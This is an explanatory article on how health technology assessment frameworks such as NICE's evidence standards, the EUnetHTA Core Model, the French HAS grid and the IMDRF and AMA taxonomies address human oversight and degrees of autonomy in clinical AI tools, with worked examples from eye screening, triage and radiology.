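# Human oversight in health technology assessment checklists for clinical AI

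## Health technology assessment and its checklists for AI tools

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the systematic evaluation of a health technology's effects, costs and wider consequences to inform decisions on adoption and payment. Health Technology Wales, which advises the Welsh health service, counts as a technology any intervention, product or service used to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, or to organise care (*Quarterly Bulletin*, 2026). This definition clearly covers software that reads scans, as well as drugs.

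The US Office of Technology Assessment first described HTA in 1976, and more than 30 countries now use it, according to *The HTA context*, a page from GIN, an international network of guideline developers. In 2020 an international task group agreed on a common definition whose key words include "multidisciplinary" and "explicit". Culyer and Husereau, in *Redefining health technology assessment*, objected that both words fit many other procedures, including the ancient practice of examining the entrails of sacrificed animals. HTA is better identified by the decision it leads to, in which someone with a budget must adopt a technology or reject it.

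HTA advice binds that person more in some places than in others. In a table in its July bulletin, the Scottish Health Technologies Group (SHTG, 2026) says the Scottish health service must consider the group's own recommendation on robot-assisted bronchoscopy. The same table includes Welsh guidance on AI-assisted ultrasound for deep vein thrombosis, which is for information only in Scotland.

"AI in HTA" can refer to the AI tools that HTA bodies assess before hospitals use them on patients, which are the subject here, or to the AI that some assessors use in their own work, for instance to sift abstracts or draft summaries. Both uses need human checking, but an error missed in a scan reading can harm a patient, while one missed in a literature search weakens the evidence given to a committee.

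### Authorisation and assessment

A regulator decides whether a manufacturer may sell a device, while an HTA body advises whether a health system should use it and pay for it. In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates the safety, quality and efficacy of medical devices, including software. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) is the HTA body for England. According to the user guide to NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies*, a full NICE evaluation takes about a year, includes an independent committee's appraisal of clinical and cost effectiveness, and results in a recommendation for or against use in the National Health Service (NHS). NICE also publishes quicker briefings that describe a device and its evidence but make no recommendation.

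A regulator checks whether the device is safe and performs as the manufacturer claims for its intended purpose, meaning the use, users and patients the manufacturer has named. An HTA body compares the device with the care that patients get now, which is called the comparator. An AI tool can therefore meet the regulator's requirements and still add nothing to what a hospital already does.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/2282* (2021) lets member states pool the clinical part of HTA through joint assessments. Under the implementing rules for devices, the formal decision to select a device for joint assessment can start only after the device has its certificate. AI software is one of the selection criteria, but only within the high-risk classes that the regulation covers. Little of this joint work has reached AI so far. Barbuto (2026), in *Update from the European Commission on the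 HTA Regulation*, counted 18 joint assessments started by late June and one completed. The completed assessment, led by Ireland and Germany, was of a medicine for a childhood brain tumour, according to NCPE's *Major milestone under the EU HTA Regulation* (2026). The first two devices that member states agreed to select are cardiac implants, according to *EU Joint Clinical Assessment for medical technologies* (2026) by the trade association MedTech Europe. For now, assessing AI tools is mostly national work. National authorities would still make the final decisions in any case, because the regulation bars value judgements from the joint reports and leaves pricing and reimbursement to each state.

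### Nine domains, and where oversight could fit

Much European HTA follows the structure of the HTA Core Model, a pool of generic questions sorted into nine domains. EUnetHTA, a network of European HTA agencies, developed the model. The table draws on EUnetHTA's *HTA Core Model User Guide* (2016) and pairs each domain with a paraphrased question that could bring human oversight into an assessment.

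| Domain | What assessors examine | Where oversight could come in |
|---|---|---|
| Health problem and current use | The condition, the patients and present care | Does the technology add to standard care or replace it? |
| Technical characteristics | What the technology is, who uses it and how | Who administers it, and what skills and training do they need? |
| Safety | Direct and indirect harms, and how to reduce them | What follows from false positives and false negatives? Do harms depend on the user? |
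| Clinical effectiveness | Health benefits and, for tests, accuracy | How does the test change physicians' management decisions? |
| Costs and economic evaluation | Resources, costs and value for money | What resources, and how much of them, does delivery take? |
| Ethical analysis | Social and moral norms that bear on the technology | Does it change professional values or traditional roles? |
| Organisational aspects | Delivery, processes and management | How does it affect work processes? How does the service organise quality assurance and monitoring? |
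| Patient and social aspects | Patients' experiences and worries | How do patients perceive it? |
| Legal aspects | Patients' rights, authorisation and liability | What should assessors know where current law does not directly apply? |

The closest fits to human oversight are in technical characteristics, safety, organisation, ethics and law. None of the questions mentions AI or covers whether a person reviews an output before it takes effect. The heading "Autonomy" refers mainly to the patient's freedom to choose and does not cover how much a machine does on its own.

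EUnetHTA expects assessors to adapt each generic question to their project, so a Core Model assessment can still cover human oversight despite this gap. For example, assessors could change "Who administers the technology?" to "Does a trained reader look at every image that the software marks as normal?" But they could also correctly answer the original question by saying that a nurse operates the camera, so the assessment will cover oversight only if someone on the team thinks to include it.

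Shorter assessments make this less likely. EUnetHTA's rapid format covers only four of the domains in the table: health problem, technical characteristics, safety and clinical effectiveness. EUnetHTA's *Assessment FAQ* explains that the format keeps to these domains because their findings matter and transfer between countries. Individual countries can assess the rest. In the rapid version of the Model, EUnetHTA (2018) reduced ethics, organisation, patient and social aspects, and law to a single checklist of potential issues. Joint assessments under EU law are limited to the same four domains. This division of labour is reasonable, since staffing and professional duties differ between countries. However, a rapid assessment may establish who uses an AI tool and what effects its errors have without ever examining who monitors it or whose role it changes.

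### Why AI strains the ordinary method

In *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?*, Bélisle-Pipon, Couture and colleagues (2021) reviewed the literature on the fit between AI and HTA. They searched databases in December 2020, kept 29 of the 366 articles they found, and added 17 more through a snowball search. Of these 46 articles, 28 discussed what sets AI apart. The review groups their arguments under five headings: the technology's own features, its effects across a health system, people's expectations of it, new ethical and legal problems, and new obstacles to evaluation.

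AI tools are hard to assess because an assessment assumes a stable product, such as a drug with a fixed formula. An "unlocked" algorithm keeps learning from the data it processes and may change without its users knowing. A "locked" algorithm always gives the same result for the same data, which makes it easier to assess but not necessarily safer. Its training data become outdated as medical practice changes, and a clinic may use it on patients unlike those in the training data. Both kinds therefore need reassessment. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues favour assessment throughout a product's life, but concede that HTA agencies currently lack the resources for it.

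The review gives an example of a system-wide effect. Suppose doctors in one health system often entered the billing codes that paid best. Software trained on those records would recommend the well-paid procedures elsewhere as if they were normal practice. Each recommendation might look sensible to the clinician reading it. The fault would show only in the pattern across many patients, so a check on individual cases could miss it.

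Expectations about AI affect oversight more directly. Citing a single article, Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues describe automation bias as the belief that an AI's result is inherently better than a human's. The term more often means the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which such a belief would encourage. Citing the same article, they add that a clinician who disagrees with an AI result may need far more data to support the objection than the system used to reach the result. If so, clinicians can formally overrule the software, but doing so takes a lot of work.

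The ethical heading covers the idea that AI adds a "new decision-maker" to care, alongside the professionals, and the resulting problem of who is responsible for harm. The evaluative heading covers evidence. AI tools vary more between the test environment and the clinic than drugs or other devices do, yet most studies report technical performance and neglect the setting. This second point matters a great deal for oversight because software used with clinician review is a different intervention from the same software used without it, with different errors and costs. A study of the algorithm alone does not measure the clinician's corrections or mistakes.

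The review collects published arguments but does not test whether AI tools proved harder to assess than other technologies. Nobody in the sample argued that AI was unexceptional. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to hype and to the difficulty of publishing a paper concluding that nothing is new, and they recall similar claims made about genetics twenty years earlier. They also note that most of the articles do not clearly separate regulation from HTA, so the review cannot show which problems belong to regulators and which to HTA bodies. They are on safer ground with their narrower conclusion that HTA has to deal with the distinct features of AI whether or not anyone calls them exceptional.

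The industry association MedTech Europe (2025) also lists unpredictable evidence requirements and a lack of focus on AI among the faults of existing frameworks for digital devices. Manufacturers have an obvious interest in predictable routes to payment, but the Core Model's questions support the criticism about AI.

### Four kinds of checklist

Several groups have written checklists to fill the gap. A "checklist" here means any structured list of questions, criteria or standards that a developer answers or an assessor applies. Similar checklists can have very different effects, depending on who completes them and the consequences of the answers.

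Evidence standards set out what proof buyers should expect. NICE wrote its framework for evaluators in the health and care system, who compare a developer's evidence with it. Meeting the standards does not mean that NICE recommends or endorses a product, and it is not a route into NICE's evaluation programmes. According to NICE's *Technologies suitable for evaluation using the evidence standards framework*, the framework covers most digital products that the UK system is likely to commission, but not software embedded in a medical device. In 2022 NICE added standards for products whose performance should change over time. NICE considers the framework's points on deployment to be outside the scope of its own guidance, so a supervision requirement that appeared only among those points could reach a local buyer without a NICE committee ever considering it. The NHS also has a checklist called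 the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria. A product passes or fails on clinical safety, data protection, technical security and interoperability, and receives a score for usability and accessibility.

Reimbursement submission grids come from the payer's side, and manufacturers fill them in when they apply. In France, the national health authority, HAS, advises on whether a device should join the list of products that public insurance reimburses. After its device commission met in February 2026, HAS supported add-on reimbursement for six new devices, according to the consultancy MTRC. HAS has a dedicated grid for devices that use machine learning. The EU's joint assessments have a comparable form. The European Commission's *Health technology assessment* document list includes guidance on completing a dossier template for devices, although no payment decision follows at EU level. A reimbursement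 grid probably has the most leverage over a manufacturer, because the manufacturer has a financial stake in answering persuasively.

Research frameworks, by contrast, are voluntary. Researchers ask a panel of experts to vote on candidate items, often over several rounds, and publish the items the panel agrees on. A framework's influence depends on whether HTA bodies borrow from it, and its authority depends on who sat on the panel. Expert agreement that an item matters is not evidence that asking about it changes care.

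Reporting standards, such as CONSORT-AI for clinical trials of AI, affect HTA decisions only indirectly. They govern what an article must disclose, and researchers fill them in, usually because a journal wants them to. A trial can comply in full and show that the tool is useless. These standards matter to HTA because, if an article does not report how clinicians handled the software's output, an assessor years later cannot work out what kind of oversight produced the results.

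### One tool from authorisation to the clinic

Diabetes can damage the retina, so screening programmes photograph the back of the eye to catch the damage early. In England, trained staff then grade the photographs by checking them for signs of disease. AI can also do this. According to NICE, an AI product called EyeArt takes uploaded photographs and returns a report in under a minute, with a grade for each eye on the NHS scale.

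Authorisation came first. BlueChoice's *Retinal Telescreening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a US insurer's coverage policy, dates the Food and Drug Administration's clearance of IDx-DR to 2018 and of EyeArt to 2020. At this stage, the intended purpose covers who checks the result. A manufacturer may present the grade as a suggestion for a human grader or as a result the clinic can act on.

In a briefing on EyeArt and two rivals, NICE summarised seven observational studies with images from 199,135 people. NICE describes the innovation as automating manual grading, yet says the products would be used in addition to standard methods of detection and grading. If a grader still reads every image, the programme gains a second opinion but saves no grading time. If the grader reads only some, the assessor needs to know which ones, because both the savings and the number of missed cases depend on it.

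Health systems have taken different positions on automated grading in diabetic eye screening. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in diabetic eye screening* reports that the committee considered the technology in 2021 and wanted more research before its introduction. Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues note that Scotland has used an automated grader since 2011, though that grader follows set rules. The insurer BlueChoice treats photography with manual grading as potentially "medically necessary" and considers AI interpretation separately, so who reads the image is part of what it assesses for coverage.

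When the software reports disease, the patient normally goes on to an eye specialist, who examines the eye and can correct a false alarm. When it reports a healthy eye, the patient goes home. A missed case may then stay hidden until the next screening visit or until the patient's sight gets worse, unless the clinic has arranged for someone to read all or a sample of the photographs graded healthy. Someone also needs to read photographs too blurred for the software to grade, and to confirm after a software update that the grades are still accurate.

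## Degrees of autonomy and the places a human can take in care

Autonomy is the extent to which a clinical AI system's output takes effect in care without a human first confirming it. Use is assistive when a clinician considers the output and makes the decision, and autonomous when the output takes effect for at least some patients with no clinician reviewing the individual case. Two eye-screening clinics may run the same software with different degrees of autonomy. In one, a trained grader confirms every result, while the other sends patients home on a healthy result that nobody has checked.

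A system's accuracy is separate from its autonomy. A grader that is right 99 times in 100 has no autonomy if a person confirms each grade, and a much less accurate one has a great deal if its grades go straight to patients. High accuracy may be a reason to grant autonomy, but a developer who reports only accuracy has not told the assessor what happens to the output.

Adaptiveness, meaning whether the model changes in use, is also separate from autonomy. Clinicians can review every output of a model that its supplier updates monthly, and a hospital can act on an unchanging model's output without review. But an update that alters the rule for sending difficult cases to a human changes the system's autonomy, even if its predictions stay the same.

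Patient autonomy is a separate concept. A patient who agrees to automated grading has exercised autonomy, but still no clinician looks at the photograph.

### The regulators' categories

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, published a scale for software with its own medical purpose that is not part of a hardware device. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) categorizes software by how much its information matters to the healthcare decision and how serious the patient's condition is.

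The software's information can play one of three roles. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, software informs clinical management when it tells clinicians about treatment options or gathers relevant data for them. It drives clinical management when it aids treatment or diagnosis, triages patients or picks up early signs of disease, and so guides the next test or treatment. It treats or diagnoses when its information leads to immediate or near-term action, for example by controlling therapy through a connected device or by detecting a disease.

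The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) uses the resulting grid to measure clinical risk and has a licensed clinician apply it.

| Condition | Informs management | Drives management | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | I | I | II |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

According to FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*, the categories reflect how vital accurate information is to avoiding death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. They therefore rank the harm that wrong information could do, not how freely the software acts. Category II contains all three roles: software that diagnoses a non-serious condition, drives care in a serious one or informs care in a critical one. An assessor therefore cannot tell from the category alone what role a tool has or whether anyone checks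 it. Even when the role is "treats or diagnoses", a doctor may still confirm each diagnosis.

IMDRF's list of things that affect patient safety includes how far users rely on the output and whether they can detect an error in it. But the manufacturer's description of intended use reveals only some of the items on this list, and neither of the two factors that set the category covers whether a reviewer is present. IMDRF also did not offer the grid as a regulatory classification.

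A later supplement, IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), fills part of the gap. It mentions "varied degrees of autonomy" as a source of risk distinctive to medical software, and suggests that manufacturers explain in the statement of intended use how the software's inputs and outputs fit into the clinical workflow. An assessor could learn from this explanation whether a person is involved between the software's output and the resulting action. The supplement leaves the 2014 categories in place and is not intended as a checklist.

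### The American billing classes

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes US clinicians use to report their services to insurers. *CPT Appendix S* gives applicants for new codes a taxonomy of AI with three classes, the highest of which has three levels.

*Assistive* software provides clinically relevant data without drawing conclusions or deriving parameters such as a score, index or classification. A physician or other qualified professional has to interpret the output. Software that only marks a suspicious spot on a scan would probably count as assistive.

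*Augmentative* software derives a parameter that must differ in kind from the input, so adding up or averaging measurements is not enough. A risk score is the typical example. If no equivalent measure is in clinical use, the developer should validate the new one for its impact on patient management. AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* lists codes in this class for analyzing electrocardiograms, echocardiograms and chest images.

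*Autonomous* software derives parameters and also interprets them, with no physician involved at the time. The levels differ in what happens next:

- At Level I the software recommends a definitive diagnosis or a specific intervention, and a physician must decide whether to implement or reject it.
- At Level II the software recommends management and an action is impending, but a physician gets a reasonable opportunity to stop it beforehand, for example through an alert.
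- At Level III the software starts the action, which continues unless a physician chooses to intervene. Physicians still review performance, typically over many interventions.

Level I is surprising because an assessor would consider software that a physician must approve case by case to be in assistive use. This follows from the AMA's definitions, where "automatically" refers only to the algorithm's work in getting from input to output. The AMA is classifying who did the interpreting, which is sensible to record on a bill but does not settle who made the decision.

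For oversight, the important distinction is between Levels I and II. At Level I, nothing happens until a physician acts, whereas from Level II upwards the software's choice is carried out unless a physician intervenes. The older wording of Level II in AMA's *Appendix S Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* blurred this distinction by saying that the software's choice "may require" a professional's action to implement. This left it unclear whether the choice would be carried out if the physician did nothing. The May 2026 revision makes it much clearer that it would.

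The AMA was concerned with a different border, the one between assistive and augmentative. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* explains that applicants and reviewers needed more clarity about where all the classes begin and end, but especially these two. The need had become pressing because the number of classified codes had grown from one in 2021 to 43. The border still looks unclear for both me-too and novel products, since assistive output may use the words "risk for" while a risk score is augmentative. But a clinician can remain in charge of the decision in both classes, so putting a tool in the wrong one matters little to an assessor interested in oversight.

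### Who the human is and when they act

Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, instead base their scale on the workflow, with four configurations: silent deployment, human in the loop, human on the loop and automated. They do not present these as stages that every tool should move through, and they think a human in the loop may remain the right arrangement permanently for many applications.

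In the automated configuration, the system performs a task at scale and hands cases that meet preset criteria to people, who resolve them and also watch for safety problems. This differs from human on the loop in degree, because in both the system acts first and people monitor, audit or handle exceptions. The table therefore treats them together. It also includes the human in command, a common term for the people who decide whether and how a service uses a system.

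| Arrangement | Who the human is | When they act | What they see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent deployment | Staff who evaluate the tool | Before the tool influences care | Logged outputs beside real outcomes | The alert threshold, the target patients, the decision to go live |
| Human in the loop | Usually the clinician handling the case | Before the output takes effect | The output, plus whatever records the design puts beside it | The decision for that patient |
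| Human on the loop | Staff who audit or take over cases | After the system acts, or when it hands a case over | Escalated cases and a selection of others | The action, if there is still time to correct it |
| Human in command | Clinical leaders and managers answerable for the service | Before launch and at any time afterwards | Outcomes, safety events and workload across patients | The tool's scope and autonomy, and whether it runs at all |

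During silent deployment, the software has no autonomy because its outputs go into a log and patients receive their usual care. This makes silent deployment a good way to measure accuracy in a particular hospital and estimate how many alerts staff would receive. It cannot show whether care improves once people act on the outputs.

The information clinicians see limits how well they can oversee an AI system. A clinician who sees only "low risk" can reject the output but has little basis for doing so. A clinician who also sees the patient's history and test results on the same screen can form a separate opinion. A workflow diagram would not distinguish these cases, because both clinicians review the output at the same step.

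For a human on the loop, timing matters most. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend that evaluators ask whether staff detect errors while they can still correct them. Staff can correct a wrong appointment reminder the next morning, but by then it may be too late for a patient with a heart attack whom the system failed to escalate. Some models can return the equivalent of "I don't know" for patients unlike those in their training data, which gives staff a chance to step in. Escalation of this kind misses confident mistakes, so staff also need to review some of the cases that the system did not escalate.

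The human in command has the broadest powers but the least contact with individual patients. Poursoltan and colleagues do not use the term, but many of the responses they list for health systems belong to this role: auditing more often, narrowing a tool's scope, suspending it or withdrawing it. Someone in this role cannot catch a triage error as it happens. A clinician may reject the same bad recommendation every day but have no authority to switch the tool off. A service needs to specify who holds each role, even when one person holds several.

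### One tool, several labels

The three scales can give the same tool labels that sound contradictory but can all be correct. For example, software might read a retinal photograph and report that disease is present and the patient needs a specialist, while a doctor must approve each referral. In Poursoltan's terms, there is a human in the loop. In the AMA's taxonomy, the software is autonomous, Level I. In the IMDRF grid, it diagnoses, or perhaps only drives management if the manufacturer presents its finding as an aid to the doctor's diagnosis.

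A score that warns of deterioration in hospital patients is hard to classify for a different reason. As long as a clinician reads each alert first, the human is in the loop, the AMA class is augmentative and the IMDRF role is driving management. If the hospital then adds its own rule that any score above a threshold starts a standard set of tests, the human is on the loop at most, but the IMDRF category stays the same. The score alone is still augmentative under the AMA classification, but the tool looks like Level III if the automatic order counts as part of the output. An applicant could argue for either class, because the AMA classifies by both the output and its role in clinical care.

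The scales can rank two tools in opposite orders. An automated system that phones patients about routine matters is highly autonomous, but it would rank low in the IMDRF grid or fall outside it. Software that diagnoses strokes belongs in category IV even if a doctor confirms every result. Ratings can't be reliably converted from one scale to another, so "autonomous" in a manufacturer's submission means little unless the assessor knows which scale the manufacturer had in mind.

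### One triage product in two configurations

Hill, Pulsford and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* of how far autonomy can change while the product stays the same. They wrote the report for the Decision Support Unit, a university-based group that NICE commissions for research and training, and the views in it are their own.

Their example is a hypothetical AI triage system for urgent or primary care. When evaluators first study it, it flags higher-risk patients for a clinician to review and has no direct influence on bookings or referrals. Later, someone reconfigures it to prioritise appointments, route patients to different services or let lower-risk patients bypass clinician review, though its name and underlying model may stay the same.

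Hill and colleagues give no numbers for this, so the ones here are invented. Suppose 1,000 patients contact the service and 50 of them are seriously ill. The software flags 200 patients as higher risk, including 40 of the 50. The other ten are among the 800 it rates as lower risk. In either configuration, the software finds 80% of the seriously ill patients.

Suppose that, in the original configuration, staff triage all 1,000 patients as they always have, and the flags bring 200 of them to a clinician's attention sooner. The ten patients without a flag are no worse off than under existing care, provided staff do not take the missing flag as reassurance. The service saves no triage time.

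After the change, clinicians review only 200 patients. The software sends the 800 lower-risk patients, including the ten who are seriously ill, to a pharmacy or a routine appointment. Not reviewing these 800 both saves work and adds risk. How many of the ten come to harm depends largely on things outside the model, such as how soon a professional sees them, whether anyone audits a sample of the 800, and how easily a patient who gets worse can reach a clinician.

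This change has a different effect on each scale. In Poursoltan's terms, the flagged patients still have a human in the loop, while the other 800 move to having a human on the loop, or no human at all if no one audits. In the AMA's taxonomy, the tool was augmentative when it sorted patients into risk groups and now becomes autonomous. It is Level III if the routing happens at once and Level II if staff get a real chance to stop it. The IMDRF category stays the same because "driving clinical management" already includes triage and the patients are no sicker than before.

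IMDRF's 2025 supplement fits the case better because, under it, two otherwise identical products with different intended contexts of use are distinct devices. But the manufacturer defines the intended use, and in practice the hospital may change the settings.

Evidence from the original configuration does not automatically apply to the new one. Staff triaged the unflagged patients in that study, so good outcomes in this group were partly due to staff. Results for flagged patients are also hard to interpret. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that if an alert leads to treatment that prevents a bad outcome, the prediction later looks wrong, so effective care can make the model seem to get worse. A silent run would help, with staff caring for everyone as usual while the software logs where it would have sent each patient. Assessors could use the log to count the ill patients the new configuration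 would leave without review, but not to learn what would then happen to them.

All this supports the view that autonomy is a property of the configuration rather than the product. Hill and colleagues say much the same of AI tools in general: a service can use one tool with a clinician reviewing each output, with periodic supervision, or with escalation only in defined circumstances. The product's design still sets an upper limit on autonomy, since software with no connection to the booking system cannot book anything, but the health service chooses the level within that limit. Hill and colleagues contrast their flexible systems with a fixed tool that answers yes or no to a suspected pneumothorax (collapsed lung) on a chest X-ray. Even with that tool, the hospital decides whether a "no" leads to any action. This is part of why they want NICE to tie its guidance to a defined configuration.

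### Whether the patient can be the overseeing human

When software routes a patient to a pharmacy, the patient may be the first person able to object. Poursoltan and colleagues exclude patients from this role by defining "human" as health-system staff, though they regard patients as important stakeholders in design and evaluation. The exclusion needs an argument, because with some tools the patient is the only person present. When a conversational system phones someone at home, no clinician is on the line, but the patient can contradict the system, hang up or ask for a nurse.

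Patients can catch some errors more easily than others. Someone who has managed diabetes for years may well notice if an app suggests twice their usual dose of insulin. Someone told that their retina is healthy cannot tell whether that is true, because early damage may cause no symptoms and they have not examined the photograph. Patients may not even know there is something to check. Hill and colleagues, drawing on World Health Organization guidance, note that some patients are unaware that a large AI model has been involved in their care. They also report a concern from Canada's Drug Agency that responsibility could fall mainly on individual clinicians or patients when an organisation should carry it.

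Another reason to keep patients out of the definition is that nearly every patient-facing product would have a human in the loop if a patient's chance to object counted as one. A developer could then remove all the clinicians without changing the label. Clinical oversight requires qualified professionals with the information, time and authority to correct or stop the system. Patients have authority over their own care but usually lack the rest. It seems better to treat the patient's part as a separate safeguard, and to ask what patients learn about the tool, whether they can reach a person and how long that takes.

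### Hard cases

Some radiology software only reorders the list of scans waiting for a radiologist. Its developer can fairly say that a human reads every scan, but nobody confirms the new order before it takes effect. If 60 scans are waiting and the radiologist reads ten an hour, a scan that the software moves from fifth place to fifty-fifth waits five hours longer. That delay could be serious for a patient with a collapsed lung but trivial for one having a routine follow-up. If the department doesn't finish the list that day, the new order also determines which patients get same-day results.

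Assessors should classify a tool's autonomy separately for each decision. A tool that reorders a radiologist's reading list is autonomous in triage but has no autonomy over the diagnosis. An assessor who accepts "a radiologist reads everything" as a full answer will overlook the delay to scans moved down the list, but calling the tool autonomous without qualification wrongly suggests that it makes diagnoses alone. It also matters whether the radiologist can see and restore the original order.

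A filter that takes normal scans off the list altogether is easier to classify, although there is room for dispute. Its use is autonomous because a finding of no disease is a diagnosis, and the software makes it alone for the scans it removes. A developer might still call the filter assistive because a radiologist reads every suspicious scan and makes every diagnosis of disease. The share of scans removed affects how much is at stake but not the classification, so the use is autonomous even if the filter removes only one scan in twenty.

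When software filters out some scans, radiologists can override only the outputs that reach them, so a low override rate among the remaining scans gives no information about disease in the removed scans. If staff re-read a random sample of the removed scans, there is a human on the loop, and quick re-reading could still help some of the patients in the sample. Where two people normally read each scan and software replaces one of them, every patient still has a human reader, so the use is not autonomous, but the patient loses a second human opinion.

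The hardest case is a draft that a clinician signs without reading. Hill and colleagues describe two deployments of one documentation assistant. In the first, a clinician has to check, correct and sign each note it drafts, and the draft does not itself change any order, referral or clinical code. In the second, the assistant may fill in fields in the patient's record, suggest follow-up or trigger further steps unless someone overrides it. A clinician who signs unread drafts brings the first deployment close to the second, because notes enter the record without anyone having considered their content. Judged by what happens to the output, this is autonomous use, even though the design let the clinician intervene.

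It is difficult to tell from outside how often this happens. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that minimal editing can mean either that the drafts were accurate or that nobody looked closely. Very short review times are informative, since a clinician who signs a 400-word note four seconds after opening it has not read it. But a note that stays open for ten minutes proves little, because the clinician may have been doing something else. Frequent corrections are ambiguous too, because the reviewer may be the one who is wrong. In a study Poursoltan and colleagues cite of AI that extracted hospital quality measures from records, human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the human abstractors. Someone therefore has to check a sample of drafts against the facts of each case.

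Signing without reading also differs from automation bias, where the clinician at least looks at the output. More time might prevent unread signing but do little to reduce automation bias. For classification, the assessor can record both the arrangement the design provides for and the one the logs support. Where they differ, the logs are a better guide to the care patients are getting.

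## What the checklists ask about autonomy and oversight

So far, HTA bodies have often asked developers to describe human oversight but rarely asked for proof that it works. Assessors who must advise before an AI tool is in use have no logs of how clinicians use it, so they depend largely on the developer's answers to the checklist. For software that reads chest X-rays, for example, an HTA body can ask the developer to describe who checks the results and can require a radiologist to confirm each one. It can also ask for proof, such as a study in which radiologists using the software noticed its mistakes.

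### NICE's framework in England

NICE published its Evidence Standards Framework in December 2018 and updated it in August 2022. According to NICE's *Section C*, the framework has 21 standards in five groups, covering a product from design to deployment.

NICE sorts products into three tiers. Tier A is for products that help a service run, tier B for those that help people look after their general health, and tier C for those that diagnose or treat a condition or guide its care. Tier C has four groups: inform clinical management, drive clinical management, diagnose, and treat. NICE adapted their descriptions from the IMDRF categories. If a product has several purposes, NICE classifies it by the highest category the buyer is considering. An app that shares a patient's data for later review and can also deliver treatment belongs in the "treat" group only if the buyer wants the treatment function.

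The tier affects how much evidence of effectiveness the company needs, but the standard on professional oversight, standard 6, applies to every tier. Under NICE's *How to meet the standards*, the company should define during design how much professional oversight it expects the product to need in practice. It must describe this level clearly, and the level should be acceptable to the relevant health and care professionals and proportionate to the risk if the product fails. NICE gives three examples of what oversight may include:

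- experts review each decision or output, case by case
- someone periodically reviews trends in the outputs against best practice
- someone monitors the occasions on which professionals override the product.

Standard 6 is far more direct than anything in the EUnetHTA Core Model. A company can hardly answer it properly without saying whether a professional looks at each output. But the company chooses the level of oversight, and a product with no case-by-case review can meet the standard if professionals accept that. NICE does not say how many professionals have to agree or how the company should find out. Professionals might also accept an arrangement that doesn't work. For example, a radiologist could agree to confirm 100 AI readings an hour before anyone has checked whether she can spot errors at that speed.

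Standard 6 does not cover the time, information or authority professionals would need to override the product. It also leaves out rules for escalation, which is when the system or a member of staff passes a case to someone better placed to deal with it.

The standard covers very different products. One of NICE's examples in the "treat" group uses a phone's microphone to detect interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone to rouse the sleeper. No clinician could approve each tone before it sounds, but the company could propose that a sleep specialist check every month how often the tone sounded and what happened next, which would count as a periodic review of trends.

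An evaluator can use other standards to check the company's answer. Under standard 12, the company describes how care would change, including whether the product replaces a step or adds one, how it affects the workforce and what training its users need. Suppose a company promises under standard 6 that a clinician will review every output, then claims under standard 12 that the service will need far fewer clinicians. Both statements could be true if each review is very quick, but the evaluator should ask the company to explain.

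For tier C products, standard 14 calls for studies of the product itself in a setting relevant to UK care. NICE accepts accuracy studies for diagnostic products, though it warns that accuracy alone does not demonstrate clinical utility. The standard does not tell the company to run its studies with the oversight it described under standard 6, although one would expect the evidence standards to include a test of the reviewer. A company could therefore promise case-by-case review but submit a study of the algorithm working alone.

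Standard 15 comes closer, as it calls for a successful pilot in the UK. The pilot site may confirm that people used the product as expected, including who used it and how. An evaluator could learn from this whether the planned review took place, but the site's statement is weak evidence that the review caught anything. For AI products, NICE also suggests a trial in "silent mode" (the silent deployment that Poursoltan and colleagues describe), which cannot test the reviewer because nobody acts on the outputs.

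Under standard 16, the company and the evaluator agree on how to measure changes in performance after deployment and whom to tell about them. NICE wants a new evaluation if the product's intended purpose changes, or if added functions change both the purpose and the product's class. Removing the clinician may not meet either condition. The manufacturer of Hill and colleagues' hypothetical triage system could have described the system's purpose in the same words before and after removing the clinician. NICE's wording does not clearly require a new evaluation in that case, though a careful evaluator would probably want one.

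### The French grid

HAS asks much more about the machine learning and much less about the clinician. Its grid is an annex to the guide for manufacturers applying for reimbursement, and those whose devices use machine learning must fill it in. HAS added it in September 2020 and said it would amend the grid as the technology changed. The January 2022 version, HAS's *Informations descriptives spécifiques à fournir pour les fonctionnalités du dispositif médical* (2022), has 42 items. Manufacturers complete one grid for each "intelligent" function, and can mark an item as unsuitable for their technology if they explain why.

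The grid mentions people mainly as participants in the model's training. The manufacturer states whether the model keeps learning on its own after deployment, stays fixed, or is updated under human supervision and with validation. If a human takes part in retraining, HAS asks in which cases and, for some methods, how often and with what qualifications. If an operator labels the data, the manufacturer gives their qualifications and role.

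The grid has no matching item for ordinary use. It has no item on whether a clinician routinely reviews the outputs, how a clinician would override one, or what training users need. A clinician's intervention appears only once, as an example of how the manufacturer might deal with an anomaly, such as a fault that corrupts the input data. Other examples on the same line are informing the user, running in a reduced mode and switching to an expert system. A manufacturer may therefore have to give the qualifications of the person who labels images for retraining, but state only whether the person who reads the result is a patient or a professional.

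HAS's device commission could work out quite a lot about autonomy by reading several of the manufacturer's answers together. For software that calculates an insulin dose, the manufacturer has to name the user and state whether the output goes to that user or to another component of the device. If the dose goes straight to a pump, probably nobody confirms it first. HAS doesn't call this autonomy, and its grid uses "autonomous" to describe a model that keeps learning by itself after deployment.

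HAS also asks whether the system gives a confidence level with each decision, who receives its explanations, and whether anyone compares its outputs with professional guidelines, in real time or afterwards. The answers would help a reviewer, but a manufacturer could answer each item well for a device whose outputs no clinician ever reads.

One item asks whether it is possible to identify the people or companies responsible at each stage of the device's life, including its use. The answer could help establish who is accountable for a mistake, but it would not show whether the person responsible for use sees individual cases or can stop the device.

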